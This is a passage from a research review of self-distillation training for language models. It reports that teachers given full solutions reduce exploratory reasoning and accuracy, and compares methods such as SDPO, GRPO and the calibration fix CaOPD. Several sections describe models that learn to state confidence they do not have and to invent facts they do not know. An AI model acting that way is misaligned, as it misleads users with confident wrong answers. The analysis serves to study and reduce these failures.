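Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, and another on 800 it had written with the full solution in its prompt. The second set closely resembles filtered, unweighted refinements, except that the model saw a solution instead of a critique. On AIME24, accuracy was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and 20.2% after training on the guided ones. On the easier MATH500 problems, the figures were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%.

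All the training answers were right, so filtering for correctness could not have distinguished the two sets. Mathematics problems also contain all the information needed to solve them, but the policy lacked a way to reach the answer without being told it. The guided texts did not show such a way, and training on them taught the policy to write as if it already had the solution.

The loss of words expressing doubt may not be the whole cause, because the guided answers were also about six times shorter. Kim and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO while penalising the ten such words, even in correct answers. The penalty hurt accuracy, though less than SDPO did. They treat this as causal evidence, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the test does not fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

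An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned four models on 800 of their own reasoning texts, generated with expressions of doubt suppressed. AIME24 accuracy fell for all four, from 50.0% to 30.0% (six questions) for the DeepSeek model and from 13.3% to 6.7% (two questions) for Qwen2.5-7B.

Training on the policy's own drafts did not prevent the loss. When Kim and colleagues used SDPO with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, accuracy fell by about 40% of its original value on AIME24 and by about 15% on AMC23. GRPO improved both scores slightly. Letting the teacher change slowly with the policy made the drop larger, presumably because the teacher became more confident as the policy did.

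### Why does the same method help in chemistry?

In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments with chemistry questions, SDPO made answers both shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the variety of the tasks explains the difference. The 2,400 questions in the chemistry set fall into only six types, and the test questions are of the same types. A policy that has seen hundreds of questions of one type needs to explore less. The mathematics set has about 14,000 different problems, and the tests use other problems.

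To check this, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. However, SDPO lowered scores on other mathematics tests more when the training set was smaller. When the training set is small, confident, short answers therefore score well in training even though the model does worse on other problems.

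The effect of giving the teacher extra information also depends on the type of model. Robert and Qader describe experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which the extra information lowered the accuracy of models trained to reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms. The same information helped models trained only to follow instructions, which have less exploratory reasoning to lose.

Zhao and colleagues report gains on competition mathematics with a full reference solution, which are harder to reconcile with these losses. Their short, capped training may have limited the damage. The competition results are also noisy. Robert and Qader cite a spread of up to 15 points between two random seeds on similar tests.

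### Giving the teacher less

If a complete solution suppresses exploration, developers can give the teacher a partial hint. In Kim and colleagues' SDPO experiments with the DeepSeek model, removing the reasoning from the solution reduced the drop in accuracy, but the policy still ended less accurate than it started on both competitions. Robert and Qader mention work that found that giving the teacher only the first half of a chain of reasoning is better than giving it the whole chain.

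Another approach is to describe the method without giving the answer. Yu and colleagues, whose results Robert and Qader report, compared several hints on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. Accuracy was 63.0% without extra information, 59.5% when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3% when it had step-by-step hints that did not carry out the steps. These hints convey a skill that the student can use on other questions, while a final answer applies to only one. A stronger model taught a weaker one, so the result may not hold for self-distillation.

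Robert and Qader rank hints by how much of the solution they presuppose. The final answer is the riskiest, followed by full solutions and chains of reasoning, then plans and lists of criteria, with feedback on errors among the safest. They warn that the evidence only partly supports this order. For instance, Kaur and colleagues found that giving the teacher only the final answer left the policy close to where it started, while a full demonstration helped with short answers and hurt with long ones.

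A critique that names an error would count as one of the safer hints, but critiques can contain other information too. In Kara and Ersoy's work, the critic whose step-by-step feedback worked best had the reference solution in its prompt, so its corrections could reveal parts of it. A human critic may likewise mention a fact about the user without noticing that the prompt omits it.

*DemoPSD* (2026) argues for changing the target as well as the hint. A policy that copied the teacher exactly would lose its own way of reasoning even if nothing leaked, so the target should combine some of the teacher's guidance with some of the policy's own behaviour. The policy-anchored target has a similar purpose. With either target, a policy that reasons badly keeps some of its bad reasoning.

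### Confidence borrowed from the teacher

A policy can also copy the teacher's confidence. In the software example, a teacher given the version could truthfully state 95% confidence. A policy that learned to state the same figure would be right only half the time.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. One method they tested was SDFT, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher's prompt includes an expert demonstration. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. About half the answers were still wrong, and these must have had an average confidence of at least 94%.

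In Zhang and colleagues' results, self-distillation narrowed the gap between average confidence and accuracy in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two methods of self-distillation. Confidence rose each time, but accuracy rose more. On the science questions with Qwen3-8B and SDFT, the gap fell from 58.7 points to 48.1. Yet they conclude that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse, even though they measure overconfidence by this same gap.

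Overconfidence also has causes other than the teacher's extra information. GRPO has no such teacher, yet its calibration error (the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy) on a tool-use task with Qwen3-8B was 0.304, compared with 0.298 for SDPO. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that training rewards plausible guesses over admissions of uncertainty, which would apply to both methods.

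Their remedy, CaOPD, sets the confidence separately from the answer. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, typically eight, and a checker measures the share that are correct. This share replaces the confidence at the end of the training answer and in the teacher's prompt. The teacher grades the rest of the answer as before. On the tool-use task, adding this step to SDPO lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.298 to 0.133, while accuracy rose from 66.2% to 70.9%. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the error fell from 0.314 to 0.180 and accuracy hardly changed.

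In the software example, this would teach the policy to give a command and add that it is 50% sure. That would at least warn the user, but the policy still wouldn't ask for the version, because the method does not change the part of the answer before the confidence statement.

### Learning facts and learning to invent them

When a critique supplies a fact the policy did not know, such as a date, the policy can memorise it from the revision. Repeated training on such revisions may also teach the policy to state other dates it does not know.

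Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on question-and-answer pairs, without critiques, and varied how many contained facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a model faces an unfamiliar question, it tends to imitate the training answers to other unfamiliar questions. It invents facts if those answers stated facts, and is more likely to say it doesn't know if they were variants of "I don't know."

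Developers could therefore filter out refinements to which the policy assigns very low probability. This would remove a refinement containing an order number that appeared only in the critique, but it would also remove an equally improbable proof that demonstrates a skill the policy lacks, which is the kind of example most worth keeping. The filter would miss the software commands, because the untrained policy already writes each of them 10% of the time.

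A more direct check is to collect critiques of the same prompt from several people. If the resulting refinements conflict, and each would be wrong for the person whose critique led to the other, the prompt is missing a fact that the answer depends on. The ILF datasets have only one refinement per prompt, so they don't allow this check. Where developers can run it and it finds a missing fact, they could ask the reviser for an answer that suits everyone who might have sent the prompt, such as a question about which version the person uses, or the commands for both versions.
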